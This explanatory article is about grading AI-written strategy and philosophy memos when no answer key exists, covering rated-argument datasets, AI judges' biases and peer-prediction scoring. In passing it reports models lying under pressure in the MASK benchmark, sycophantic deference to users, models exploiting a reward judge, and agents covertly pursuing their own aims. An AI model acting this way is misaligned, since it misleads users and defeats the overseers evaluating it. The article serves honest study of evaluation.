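# Evaluating AI-generated strategic and philosophical research when answers cannot be checked

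## Which research questions have no checkable answer?

When a language model writes computer code or a mathematical proof, people can reliably check the work by running the code or going through the proof line by line. Questions in strategy and philosophy rarely allow a test of that sort. A model can write ten pages on whether an arms treaty would prevent a war, or on which moral theory is right, and a reader may have no way to tell whether the conclusion is correct.

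Researchers call the known correct answer to a question its *ground truth*. The answer key to an arithmetic test is ground truth, and so is the result of last year's election when someone grades forecasts of it. Many tests of AI systems compare the system's answers with ground truth, so they cannot be used on questions that lack it.

Much of the recent writing on this problem comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a plan in which developers build AI agents, confirm that they are not covertly pursuing their own aims, and then have them do the experimental part of alignment research. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that alignment research contains many "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Errors in these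 tasks could go unnoticed and lead to overconfident safety assessments. AISI also expects AI agents' mistakes to cluster where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

### Costly, late and never

Some answers are hard to check only because checking takes time, money or scarce expertise. Scientists agree on how to find out whether a given chemical causes cancer, for example, but doing so takes time and money. String theorists could make a fair attempt at evaluating a new piece of string theory, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, doubts that a giant team of average online gig workers could, even if someone broke the job into small tasks and AI systems debated the relevant considerations in front of them.

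Other questions have answers that will become known too late to help. A forecast about the 2060s cannot be checked now, when someone has to decide whether to trust the forecaster. Carlsmith describes a partial remedy, which is to ask a model about events that happened after its training data end. This works for short horizons. To test a model over decades, developers would have to train it from scratch on old text alone, at much greater expense, and skill over two years may be weak evidence of skill over forty.

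There are also questions that no observation or proof will settle, such as whether people have free will or whether utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being) is the best moral theory. Philosophers have argued about both for centuries without agreeing on a way to resolve them.

A question can move between these groups. Carlsmith notes that several hypotheses about how AI systems might deceive their developers were purely theoretical at first, and that researchers could test them once the systems became capable enough.

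### Two definitions

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, evaluators check whether a crisp metric improved. "Normal science", in which Carlsmith includes mathematics, has fuzzier standards, but experiments keep correcting the ideas, or formal methods show whether the reasoning holds. *Conceptual research* is the remaining work, which neither empirical tests nor formal methods can readily evaluate when someone needs to evaluate it, so people have to rely on thinking and arguing about it. Philosophy, futurism and some political debate are the standard examples. Einstein's theory of relativity, though conceptually deep, does not count because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

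In the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong, one reader gave an example of conceptual thinking in ordinary biology. Two measurements of how long the brain takes to reabsorb a neurotransmitter conflict, with one giving about one millisecond and the other about ten. Repeating the experiments would reproduce both numbers, so somebody has to think of the possibility that one experiment does not measure what researchers think it measures. Carlsmith agreed, but replied that biologists could probably test that suggestion once somebody made it. The commenter's next objection is harder to answer. If an AI system points out a gap in a paper, a reader can usually confirm it, but the reader has no comparable way to check a report that nothing is missing. Omissions are therefore hard to detect even in fields with good experiments.

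Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, start from the question instead of the research. A *conceptual question*, in their definition, has two properties:

- no ground truth is realistically accessible, and there is no widely accepted method for resolving the question;
- people can make progress on it by considering and debating arguments.

Questions about ethics, free will and consciousness qualify. The question of whether a fast algorithm exists for splitting numbers into their prime factors is excluded, however hard it is, because mathematicians know what would count as an answer. The second property excludes questions whose answers are lost, such as what Julius Caesar dreamt on a particular night, because debate would bring no one closer to knowing.

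The two definitions overlap heavily but can disagree about particular cases. A forecast for 2060 is conceptual research as Carlsmith describes it, but whether it is also a conceptual question depends on whether one regards professional forecasters' methods as widely accepted. Philosophy fits both definitions, and Carlsmith (2026) suggests in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that it may be especially difficult to evaluate, even compared with other conceptual research.

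Many subjects mix questions that have checkable answers with questions that don't. Cooper and colleagues give the example of voting theory, where a mathematician can prove that a set of requirements for a voting rule is contradictory, but people can still argue about which requirements the rule ought to meet. Strategic research usually includes both kinds of question too.

### An example: a pause agreement

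One question with no checkable answer is whether a binding pause agreement between the two leading AI developers would lower or raise the risk of catastrophe. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said in September 2026 that AI development needs to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing down without halting training, and argued that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei as later calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible.

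Several parts of the question have answers but take a lot of work to check. Lawyers and courts could say whether competition law allows two rivals to sign such an agreement. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have ongoing access like that of employees, and a company could test whether such a team would notice secret training by hiding a training run from it as an exercise. Real proposals often lack details of this kind. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's plan for shared limits between companies leaves open where the first limit would sit, who would check compliance and what would follow a breach. Another part of the question is how a company behaves when it suspects the other of cheating. Irving (2026) observes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a promise to pause if others do commits a company to act on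 ambiguous evidence, which companies tend not to do. Companies' past conduct would provide some evidence about this.

Other parts are forecasts, such as whether a developer outside the agreement, perhaps in China, would take the lead, and whether work would start again after a pause. The pseudonymous author wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, expects investors to lose interest during a pause and progress to stall for a long time. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of a very long stop is low. If the companies did pause, the following decades would show who was right, but too late to help anyone deciding now.

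Waiting would not settle the rest. Claiming that the agreement lowered the risk means comparing a world that has it with a world that does not, and people will live through only one of the two. If no catastrophe comes, the agreement may have worked or the world may have been lucky. Analysts therefore turn to other cases, as Amodei does with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles, but people can dispute whether a missile is enough like an AI model for the comparison to hold. The answer also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. For wolajacy, never building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be worse than a moderate risk of human extinction. Grace considers the stakes of too much regulation minuscule compared with those of too little. Two analysts could agree on every forecast and still give opposite answers because only one of them counts a permanent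 halt as a catastrophe.

A government official might put the question to several AI systems, each of which writes a memo. One memo concludes that the agreement would lower the risk by giving safety researchers time. A second concludes that it would raise the risk by handing the lead to a less careful developer. A third agrees with the first for different reasons, but misdescribes how inspections would work. The official can catch the mistake about inspections and send the paragraph on competition law to a lawyer, but nobody can mark the conclusions right or wrong.

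### Truth, honesty and quality of argument

If the official wants to score the memos anyway, it matters what the score is meant to measure. A memo is true if its conclusion is correct. It is honest if it reports what its author believes. It is well argued if its reasons support its conclusion and it deals with the serious objections. A memo can have any one of these qualities without the others.

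*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, made so that the listener will accept it as true. Whether language models have beliefs in the human sense is disputed, so the researchers used an observable substitute, the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. For each of 1,500 examples, they asked the model about a fact in neutral terms and separately gave it a task in which a false statement about that fact would be useful. They counted a lie if the statement under pressure contradicted the neutral answer, and an inaccuracy if the neutral answer contradicted ground truth. The more capable models of early 2025 tended to be accurate on over 70 per cent of the examples, but no model in the published comparison was explicitly honest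 on more than 46 per cent.

Comparing a model's statement with its belief requires no ground truth, so in principle the official could use the same procedure to check whether a pause memo was honest. In practice, this works only if the model has a stable belief. Ren and colleagues recorded "no belief" when a model's neutral answers were inconsistent, and they avoided subjective or widely debated questions, which rules out the pause agreement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes honesty as "operationally undefined" wherever researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true. Even honesty would not be enough, because an honest system can still state falsehoods systematically. *Truthful AI* (2021) makes this point and adds that a future system might change its beliefs whenever it wanted to say something false.

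On conceptual questions, the quality of an argument is the easiest of the three to judge. Cooper and colleagues built a dataset of rated arguments on this premise. In their example, Alice proposes utilitarianism, and Bob objects that it runs into trouble when amounts of well-being are infinite. A reader can see without knowing whether utilitarianism is right that the objection is sensible, or that it becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice has already limited the theory to finite cases. Carlsmith similarly observes that professional philosophers agree to a reasonable extent on which work is good and much less on the answers. There is less support for the assumption that good arguments lead to true conclusions. Cooper and colleagues defend it mainly by noting that people reach philosophical conclusions by weighing arguments, but people can do that for a long time and end up wrong.

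### Measuring an answer and rewarding its author

The official may want to know how good each memo is, while a developer may want to reward the model that writes the memos for being honest. These aims are easy to confuse, and one score can serve both, since a developer can train a model directly on evaluation results. But a score that serves one aim well may serve the other badly.

In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) studied classes where students grade one another's work and then receive a mark for how well they graded. Peer prediction methods compute such marks without ground truth, by comparing each person's reports with those of others. Most theoretical work on these methods is about whether honest reporting earns the highest reward on average. Burrell and Schoenebeck added a separate requirement, measurement integrity, which is that the reward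 each person actually receives should reflect the quality of that person's reports. For example, a student with an 80 per cent chance of an A and a 20 per cent chance of an F gets roughly a B on average, but actually receives either an A or an F.

They tested the methods in simulations and on real grading data from four semesters. Compared with simple baselines, the published methods mostly failed to show significant measurement integrity, and the ones that measured quality best were highly susceptible to strategic reporting by students. In some cases, a realistic statistical model of the grading process improved both a method's accuracy and its resistance to strategic reporting, so the trade-off is not absolute. A classroom is a special setting, with a handful of grades per student, and the trade-off could be much larger or smaller for AI systems writing memos.

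### Correlation and AUC

The most direct way to score the memos is to ask another language model, called an *AI judge*, to rate each one or pick the better of two. Researchers usually check such a judge against people. Ren and colleagues used one to identify which answer a response ultimately gave, and their own labels for 150 examples matched the automated ones 86.4 per cent of the time. That task is much more narrowly defined than judging whether a memo's reasoning is sound.

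Checks of this kind often report a *correlation*, which runs from −1 to +1 and describes how closely two lists of numbers move together, with 0 meaning no such relation. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of +0.87) but also tended to lie more (a correlation of −0.60 between computing power and honesty).

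*AUC*, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen good item above a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose six memos are sound and four are flawed, giving 24 pairs that each contain one sound and one flawed memo. If the score puts the sound memo higher in 18 of those pairs, the AUC is 18/24, or 0.75. Burrell and Schoenebeck used AUC to summarise how well each method measured the quality of students' grading.

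Computing an AUC requires knowing which memos are sound, and computing a correlation requires a second set of numbers to compare with the scores. Researchers can build this information into a simulation. It doesn't exist for memos on the pause agreement, where the closest substitute is the opinion of people who know the subject well.

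## How well do experts and AI judges grade such work directly?

The simplest way to grade the pause memos is to ask an expert on AI policy, or an AI judge, how good they are. A more elaborate method is worth using only if it does better than this. To test AI judges, researchers need a large set of expert grades for comparison, and Cooper and colleagues produced one for conceptual questions.

### A dataset of rated critiques

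The 2025 version of their dataset contains 442 texts that each argue for a position, and 951 critiques of them. The positions come from books, magazines, blogs, students' coursework and other sources, and cover subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. To find difficult ones, the researchers had models write many critiques, asked the best AI judges to rate them, and kept some on which the judges disagreed. They also added some that the judges rated highly, deservedly or not.

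Six people supplied 1,458 ratings. Emery Cooper rated all but five of the critiques, so a model's score on the dataset largely measures how closely its ratings match those of one careful person. Each rating took 5 to 15 minutes when the texts were short. At ten minutes each, the full set would take about 240 hours of expert time, which is one reason to want an AI judge that can do the work.

The researchers start from the premise that arguments are easier to grade than conclusions. In support, they note that philosophers have settled few of their major debates, but that opponents often agree on which arguments matter, and textbooks mostly teach the arguments. Raters see each critique next to the text it criticises, so they can tell which points the author has already addressed.

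Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

- *centrality*: how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false;
- *strength*: how far the critique refutes those claims;
- *correctness*: how much of what the critique states is true;
- *clarity*: whether a reader who makes an effort can tell what the critique is arguing;
- *dead weight*: how much of the text contributes nothing to the argument;
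- *single issue*: whether the critique sticks to one point;
- *overall*: how good the critique is, all things considered.

Suppose a critic points out that one of the pause memos misdescribes how inspections would work. The critique is strong because the memo is wrong about this. Its centrality depends on how much of the memo's case rests on inspections. If a quarter of the case rests on them, strength times centrality is about 0.25, and a reader whom the memo had fully convinced should lose about a quarter of that confidence. Raters start from this product when they choose the overall score, then adjust for qualities such as insight, errors and padding. Critics seldom state exactly which claim they are attacking, so two raters can reasonably divide a low score differently between strength and centrality. The researchers therefore compare only the product.

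Raters give no credit for strength when a critic points out that most philosophers reject a view, since this is an appeal to authority. They also usually give no credit for saying that a policy could have other downsides without naming any, because everyone who supports the policy already knows that. Cooper and colleagues call such points "priced in".

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that only describe what is. One position in the dataset is an attempted counterexample with two premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises look descriptive, since the first is about what someone believes and the second is about the accuracy of those beliefs.

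One critique objects that the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because someone who thinks Bertie has no moral duties can still agree that Aunt Dahlia believes he has one. The three experts who rated this critique gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05.

A better critique objects to the premise that all Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. That premise implies that whenever she believes somebody ought to do something, they ought to do it. This is a moral claim, so the argument contains an "ought" from the start. The same experts scored this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

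Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the mistaken critique 0.9 overall, with 0.9 for strength and the maximum 1 for correctness. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the premise describes a belief, but it still concluded that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and called the critique excellent. This was one of the model's largest errors on the dataset, but Cooper and colleagues describe it as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thinking. They found that including a few worked examples in the prompt could make models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these errors.

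### Ranking critiques

Cooper and colleagues score AI judges in two ways. For the *weighted pairwise ranking error*, they take two critiques of the same position and check whether the AI judge puts them in the same order as the human expert. If the expert gave one critique the higher rating *a* and the other the lower rating *b*, the judge's loss on that pair is

- 0 if the judge ranks them in the same order;
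- (*a* − *b*)/2 if the judge rates them equally;
- *a* − *b* if the judge ranks them in the opposite order.

They average these losses over all the pairs for a position and then over positions. Cooper rated the two Aunt Dahlia critiques 0 and 1, so a judge that reverses them gets a loss of 1. Reversing two critiques that Cooper rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives a loss of only 0.02, which makes sense because a gap that small may be noise.

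Among the models of September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, with an average loss of 0.080. Random guessing scored 0.173, and two of the smallest models did no better. A guesser gets about half of the pairs wrong, so a judge that reversed every pair would score roughly 0.35. GPT-5's loss was a little under a quarter of that maximum. Newer and larger models generally did better than older and smaller ones from the same company. They could have done worse, because companies also train models to please users and to be cautious about controversial ideas, either of which could make them worse critics.

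Having models write out long reasoning before answering made little difference. It improved Claude Opus 4.1's score from 0.090 to 0.086 but worsened Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, and most of the differences were small compared with the statistical uncertainty. The researchers' best guess is that companies train this ability mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that it does not carry over to philosophy.

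Their prompt told every model to think step by step, though, so the comparison shows only that specially trained reasoning added little to ordinary step-by-step reasoning. In a later experiment, described in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking error of 0.065 when it gave its rating immediately, with almost no reasoning, and 0.050 when it reasoned first. The test was small and may have used easier pairs than the 2025 ranking, so 0.050 is not strictly comparable with GPT-5's 0.080, but the two figures suggest that AI judges have improved.

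### Comparing AI judges with a second expert

A judge can rank critiques well and still badly misjudge how good each one is. If Claude Opus 4 had given the better Aunt Dahlia critique 0.95, it would have received no penalty for that pair, even though it gave a worthless argument 0.9. Cooper and colleagues therefore also use a *custom weighted loss*, which adds up the differences between the judge's scores and the expert's, with the overall score counting for half. For the mistaken Aunt Dahlia critique, the sum is as follows.

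| Scale | Weight | Cooper's score | Claude Opus 4's score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Strength × centrality | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Correctness | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Clarity | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dead weight | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | | 0.73 |

Caspar Oesterheld, another of the experts, gave this critique the same scores as Cooper except for correctness, which he scored 0.2, for a loss of 0.02. When the human rater scores a critique below 0.5 for clarity, only the clarity and overall scores count, because nobody can sensibly rate the strength of an argument they can't understand.

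This loss allows a comparison between AI judges and people. On the 209 critiques that Oesterheld and Cooper both rated, the average loss against Cooper's original ratings was 0.139 for Oesterheld and 0.208 for GPT-5. Two other raters, who covered about half as many critiques, scored 0.159 and 0.151, while GPT-5 scored 0.204 and 0.211 on the same ones. (These losses can't be compared with GPT-5's ranking error of 0.080, which is on a different scale.) GPT-5 was further from Cooper's ratings than any of the three colleagues was, though not by a wide margin, and Cooper and colleagues concluded that top models were beginning to get close to expert performance.

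This comparison may overstate how well human experts do. The raters worked on the same project and used a rubric they knew well, so they may agree with one another more than outside philosophers would. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

### What discussion settled

The researchers also tested how far experts can agree if they have time to talk. Four people each rated the same 52 critiques without seeing the others' ratings, and two more people rated some of them. The group then discussed their disagreements in writing and in two meetings that took seven to eight hours in total. They were to change a rating because of an argument, never just because other people disagreed.

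Before the discussion, the raters' average distance from the group's final average, measured with the custom loss, ranged from 0.081 to 0.127. Afterwards it ranged from 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's distance was 0.169. Some of the improvement came from double-checking. Before talking to anyone, Cooper rechecked most of her ratings, and their distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077, although her checked ratings also fed into that average. She had the best AI judges' ratings available at the time but thought they helped little compared with the double-checking.

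Most of the large disagreements were about what a text meant or how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. Others arose because someone had misjudged by eye what share of a critique's claims were correct, and these were easy to resolve. By the end, the raters were within 0.3 of one another in the vast majority of cases. They agreed closely about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was right. This is the most direct evidence in the dataset that people can grade an argument without agreeing on the answer, but it comes from a few colleagues.

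Three large disagreements remained. In the first, raters still found each other's interpretations of the text implausible. The second was over a critique of the position that a person is unfree only if somebody else restricts them. The critic imagines one person born without legs and another whose government removes their legs at birth, and argues that it would be odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall and three others gave it between 0.70 and 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the example. The third was over an objection to a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The objection was that people have a right to choose where they live, and its four overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, partly because raters disagreed about whether anyone who makes such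 a proposal has already taken that right into account.

Disagreements like these would matter greatly for the pause memos. Whether a permanent halt to AI development counts as a catastrophe depends partly on intuition. Any official who reads an argument for a pause will also wonder which objections its author has already weighed.

### Newer results

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) expanded the dataset to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, and named it LMCA, for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the main score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' ratings, multiplied by 100. Like the ranking error, this score does not penalise a judge for rating every critique too high by the same amount, such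 as 0.2, because a constant shift does not change a correlation.

The experts' ratings are noisy, so even an ideal judge would not score 100. The researchers estimate a ceiling of about 85, based on how closely the raters agree. In August 2026 the best models were well below this, but scores had been rising steadily since late 2024, and the researchers roughly estimated that models would start to reach the ceiling in about a year. The dataset makes up 60 per cent of their wider index of conceptual reasoning, and the rest is a consistency test and multiple-choice questions on decision theory. Claude Opus 5 led the index with 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91. The decision theory questions have correct answers, and Claude Fable 5 got 98 per cent of them right.

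METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, has also used the dataset, for example to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest tests of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but much stronger at coding.

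### Judging the argument or the style?

A model that scores well as a judge may not be following the arguments. In the 2025 dataset, most model-written critiques are weak, and nearly all of the researchers' own long critiques are strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a judge could do well just by picking up on these patterns. Judges also sometimes like a critique because it sounds like good philosophy.

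*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes experiments in which researchers further trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, on the expert ratings. The model gave each critique a single digit from 0 to 9, with no written reasoning, and was tested on critiques it had not seen. Before this training, it often gave high marks to very bad critiques, especially ones written by other models. One test set had 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The untrained model gave them an average of 0.72, and gave 29 per cent of them at least 0.9. It gave scores that high to only 10 per cent of equally bad critiques written by people. After training, it gave none of the bad critiques 0.9 or more.

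Fluent, confident prose may have impressed the untrained judge. But the researchers had chosen some of the model-written critiques because AI judges overrated them, which would produce the same pattern. To test whether training had only taught the judge to recognise a style, they had the critiques reworded. The trained judge kept its advantage on the reworded versions, and its ratings hardly changed. Results on Chinese translations were more mixed, and the trained judge did worse than the untrained one in two of five runs. In one of the other runs, longer training cut the judge's error on the translations by about a third, so the researchers may have stopped training too early. Rewording preserves some superficial features, such as how many points a critique makes, so the experiment rules out only the simplest explanations for the trained judge's advantage.

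Training on only a few hundred rated critiques per run closed about half of the gap between the small model and Claude Opus, so improving AI judges of conceptual work may take little data. Developers would like to use such judges to train other models to argue well. The researchers expect a serious problem with this, because a model rewarded by a judge can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better.

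### Biases and unstable verdicts

The dataset compares AI judges with experts under favourable conditions, with a detailed prompt and one critique at a time. Grading strategy memos requires many choices that can change the result. *LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella et al., 2025) reviews this problem for business scholars, who increasingly use language models to score business plans, investor pitches and company announcements.

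Several of the biases they describe would affect the pause memos. When an AI judge compares two texts, its choice can depend on their order. Judges tend to reward longer and more polished texts even if the content is no better. They can also favour writing that resembles their own, so a memo may score higher if models from the same company wrote and graded it. Models trained on human approval often defer to the user's stated opinions, so if an official mentions supporting a pause, the judge may give higher marks to memos that agree.

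Judges can also mark a text down for expressing uncertainty, even when its content is correct. This bias is particularly harmful for conceptual questions. For example, a careful memo on a pause agreement should admit many doubts, and a biased judge would prefer a memo that hid them.

AI judges' ratings are also unstable. Changing one verb in the prompt can change the rating of the same text. Mizrahi and colleagues, cited by Camuffo and colleagues, analysed 6.5 million evaluations across 20 models and 39 tasks and found that results from a single prompt were unreliable. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, even at the setting that should make its output repeatable. Companies also update their models, so a grade from March may not match one from June. Sometimes the judgement is fine, but the software extracts the wrong score from the judge's text.

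Business researchers have found similar problems with strategy texts. In a study of business models, Doshi and colleagues called individual AI evaluations "inconsistent and biased", but found that combining evaluations from several models, prompts and assigned roles improved agreement with human experts. Carlson and Burbano classified sustainability claims in Kickstarter crowdfunding projects and showed that the choice of prompt and model could lead researchers to different conclusions. Camuffo and colleagues found substantial variation in their tests even on simple tasks. They expect it to be worse on complicated ones, and judging a ten-page memo on an arms or AI treaty is much more complicated than any of the tasks in these studies.

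Simple remedies include showing each pair of memos in both orders, using several prompts and several companies' models, and averaging the results. Averaging works well against random variation but doesn't remove errors that most of the models share. Camuffo and colleagues also warn that researchers could try prompts until one produces the result they want, and recommend writing down the procedure in advance. They advise against letting an AI evaluation decide anything when the harm from a mistake would outweigh the time saved. Government policy on a pause agreement would clearly be such a case.

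### Choosing between research proposals

People who direct research also have to decide which projects are worth doing, and AI judges look weaker at this than at grading critiques. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and with only 92 pairs, luck alone can easily move a score by five percentage points. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and found that newer models did no better. Two scored close to chance, and a third, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

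Even human experts would disagree with the labels on almost one pair in four. Deciding which proposal is better usually involves predicting what the research will find and how useful that will be, so it is closer to grading a conclusion than an argument. That may be why models that nearly match experts on critiques do so much worse on proposals.

AI-written proposals show a similar split in quality. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) used a test they call SnyderBench to compare language models' research ideas with the published work of Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics. They showed 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers and asked each model 15 times to propose a study with an important causal question and a convincing way to answer it. Doctoral students and AI judges compared the proposals with shortened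 versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. They judged separately which study's design would better answer its own question and which study would teach people more about something important.

On design, graders preferred GPT-4's proposals to Snyder's only 9 per cent of the time. Nearly all the leading models released since January 2026 beat Snyder on this measure. Their proposals used natural experiments, in which an accident of law or history separates otherwise similar groups. Older models had simply compared states that adopted a policy with states that did not. But graders found the newer models' questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's.

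But the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. They may have preferred Snyder's questions on average while disagreeing about particular pairs, in which case their grades would be weak evidence about any single proposal. Hall and Myers consider two explanations for why the models' questions did worse. Models may lack a sense of what makes political research important, or people may value a question partly because a person came up with it. The graders did not know who had written what, so the second explanation works only if they could often guess.

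Research design has fairly explicit standards, and graders can look for specific flaws, such as two groups that differ in some way besides the policy. There are no comparable standards for the importance of a question, so it is hard to say how far AI systems lag behind people at choosing questions, or what it would take for them to catch up. Other attempts to measure research judgement also disagree. Hall and Myers mention an October 2026 analysis by P-Zero in which models showed better taste in AI experiments than human experts. But when METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations, staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports.

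### Philosophers as graders

Professional philosophers have given AI writing mixed reviews. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, notes that journals now receive many AI-generated papers of dubious quality, and that models tend to dwell on minor technical points. By the criteria of the rated-arguments dataset, such work may score well on correctness but badly on centrality. Strohmaier knows of no well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem. He still expects AI to become valuable in philosophy, because it can test theories against far more counterexamples than a person could. If he is right, philosophers will have to grade far more material than they do now.

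A philosopher's grade may also depend on knowing who wrote the text. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a three-year study in which Meng, Liu and colleagues interviewed 16 philosophy scholars about AI and had them rate philosophical responses without knowing who wrote them. In interviews, the scholars first resisted AI, then accepted it as a tool, and then argued on principle that it does not really do philosophy because it lacks understanding, a body and responsibility. In the blind ratings, the same scholars credited AI responses with a kind of originality they associated with human philosophers.

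The scholars may have unfairly raised their standards as the technology improved. Meng and colleagues prefer a more charitable explanation, that contact with AI led the scholars to think harder about what philosophy is. Weinberg suspects that both explanations are partly true. The two sets of answers need not contradict each other, since a person can think a text is original and also deny that its author understands it. With only 16 participants, the study cannot show how common the pattern is.

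An official who wants experts to grade the memos on their content should at least remove the authors' names, though this may not be enough. Cooper and colleagues hid the source of each critique from their raters but found that it was often obvious when a language model had written one.

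## How does peer prediction reward honesty without an answer key?

Expert grading is slow and AI judges have biases, so it would be useful to score the pause memos without asking anyone how good they are. *Peer prediction* scores each participant's answer by how well it helps predict other participants' answers. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) developed the method for online ratings, restaurant guides and academic reviews. People in these settings may be tempted to be kind or save effort, and often nobody can check what they report.

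To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the official asks each writer for a one-word answer instead of a memo. The writer says whether the pause agreement would "lower" or "raise" the risk of catastrophe. Each writer has studied the question and formed a private impression, which economists call a *signal*. The official can't see the signals and wants the writers to report them honestly. The writers care only about their scores, which the official could convert into money for a person or a training reward for a language model.

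### Why paying for agreement fails

The obvious scheme, paying two writers whenever they give the same answer, can reward dishonesty. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with an eBay seller who has an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience with this seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one. If the site pays for agreement, the unlucky buyer expects to earn more by reporting a good experience, so the bad one goes unreported.

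The same would happen with the memos if most analysts expected a pause to lower the risk. A writer who found a strong argument on the other side would expect to be in the minority and would earn more by keeping quiet about it. The scheme therefore penalizes rare but honest views, which are often the most useful ones to the official.

### Scoring a forecast

Miller and colleagues treat each answer as a forecast of what someone else will answer, and pay according to the forecast's accuracy. This requires a *proper scoring rule*, under which forecasters earn the most on average by stating the probabilities they believe.

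Some payment rules that look reasonable reward exaggeration over honesty. Suppose a weather forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70 per cent, and is paid the probability they gave to whatever happens. Saying 70 per cent earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while saying 100 per cent earns 0.70.

The *logarithmic scoring rule* instead gives a score equal to the natural logarithm of that probability. The expected score is now 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3, or about −0.611, for saying 70 per cent, and about −0.765 for saying 90 per cent. Saying 100 per cent brings an infinite penalty if the day is dry. For someone who believes the probabilities are *p* and states *q*, the expected score is the sum of *p* × ln *q* over the possible outcomes, which is largest when *q* equals *p*. The scores are negative because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, but the official can add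 the same amount to every score without changing anyone's incentives. Other proper scoring rules avoid the infinite penalty, and Miller and colleagues' results hold for those too.

The writers need only report "lowers" or "raises", not probabilities. The official then works out what someone with that signal should expect a peer to say.

### The pause agreement in numbers

Suppose everyone, including the official, initially thinks the agreement is equally likely to lower or raise the risk. If it would lower the risk, each writer who studies the question has an 80 per cent chance of getting the signal "lowers". If it would raise the risk, that chance is 30 per cent. Given the agreement's true effect, the writers' signals are independent.

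A writer who gets the signal "lowers" should now think that the agreement lowers the risk with probability

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.727.

The chance that a second writer also got "lowers" is therefore

0.727 × 0.8 + 0.273 × 0.3 = 0.664.

For a writer whose signal was "raises", the same calculation gives a 0.411 chance that a peer's signal was "lowers". If a writer answers "lowers", the official records a 0.664 probability that a randomly chosen peer will also answer "lowers", and if the writer answers "raises", the official records 0.411. The official then pays the writer the logarithm of the probability that this forecast gave to the peer's actual answer.

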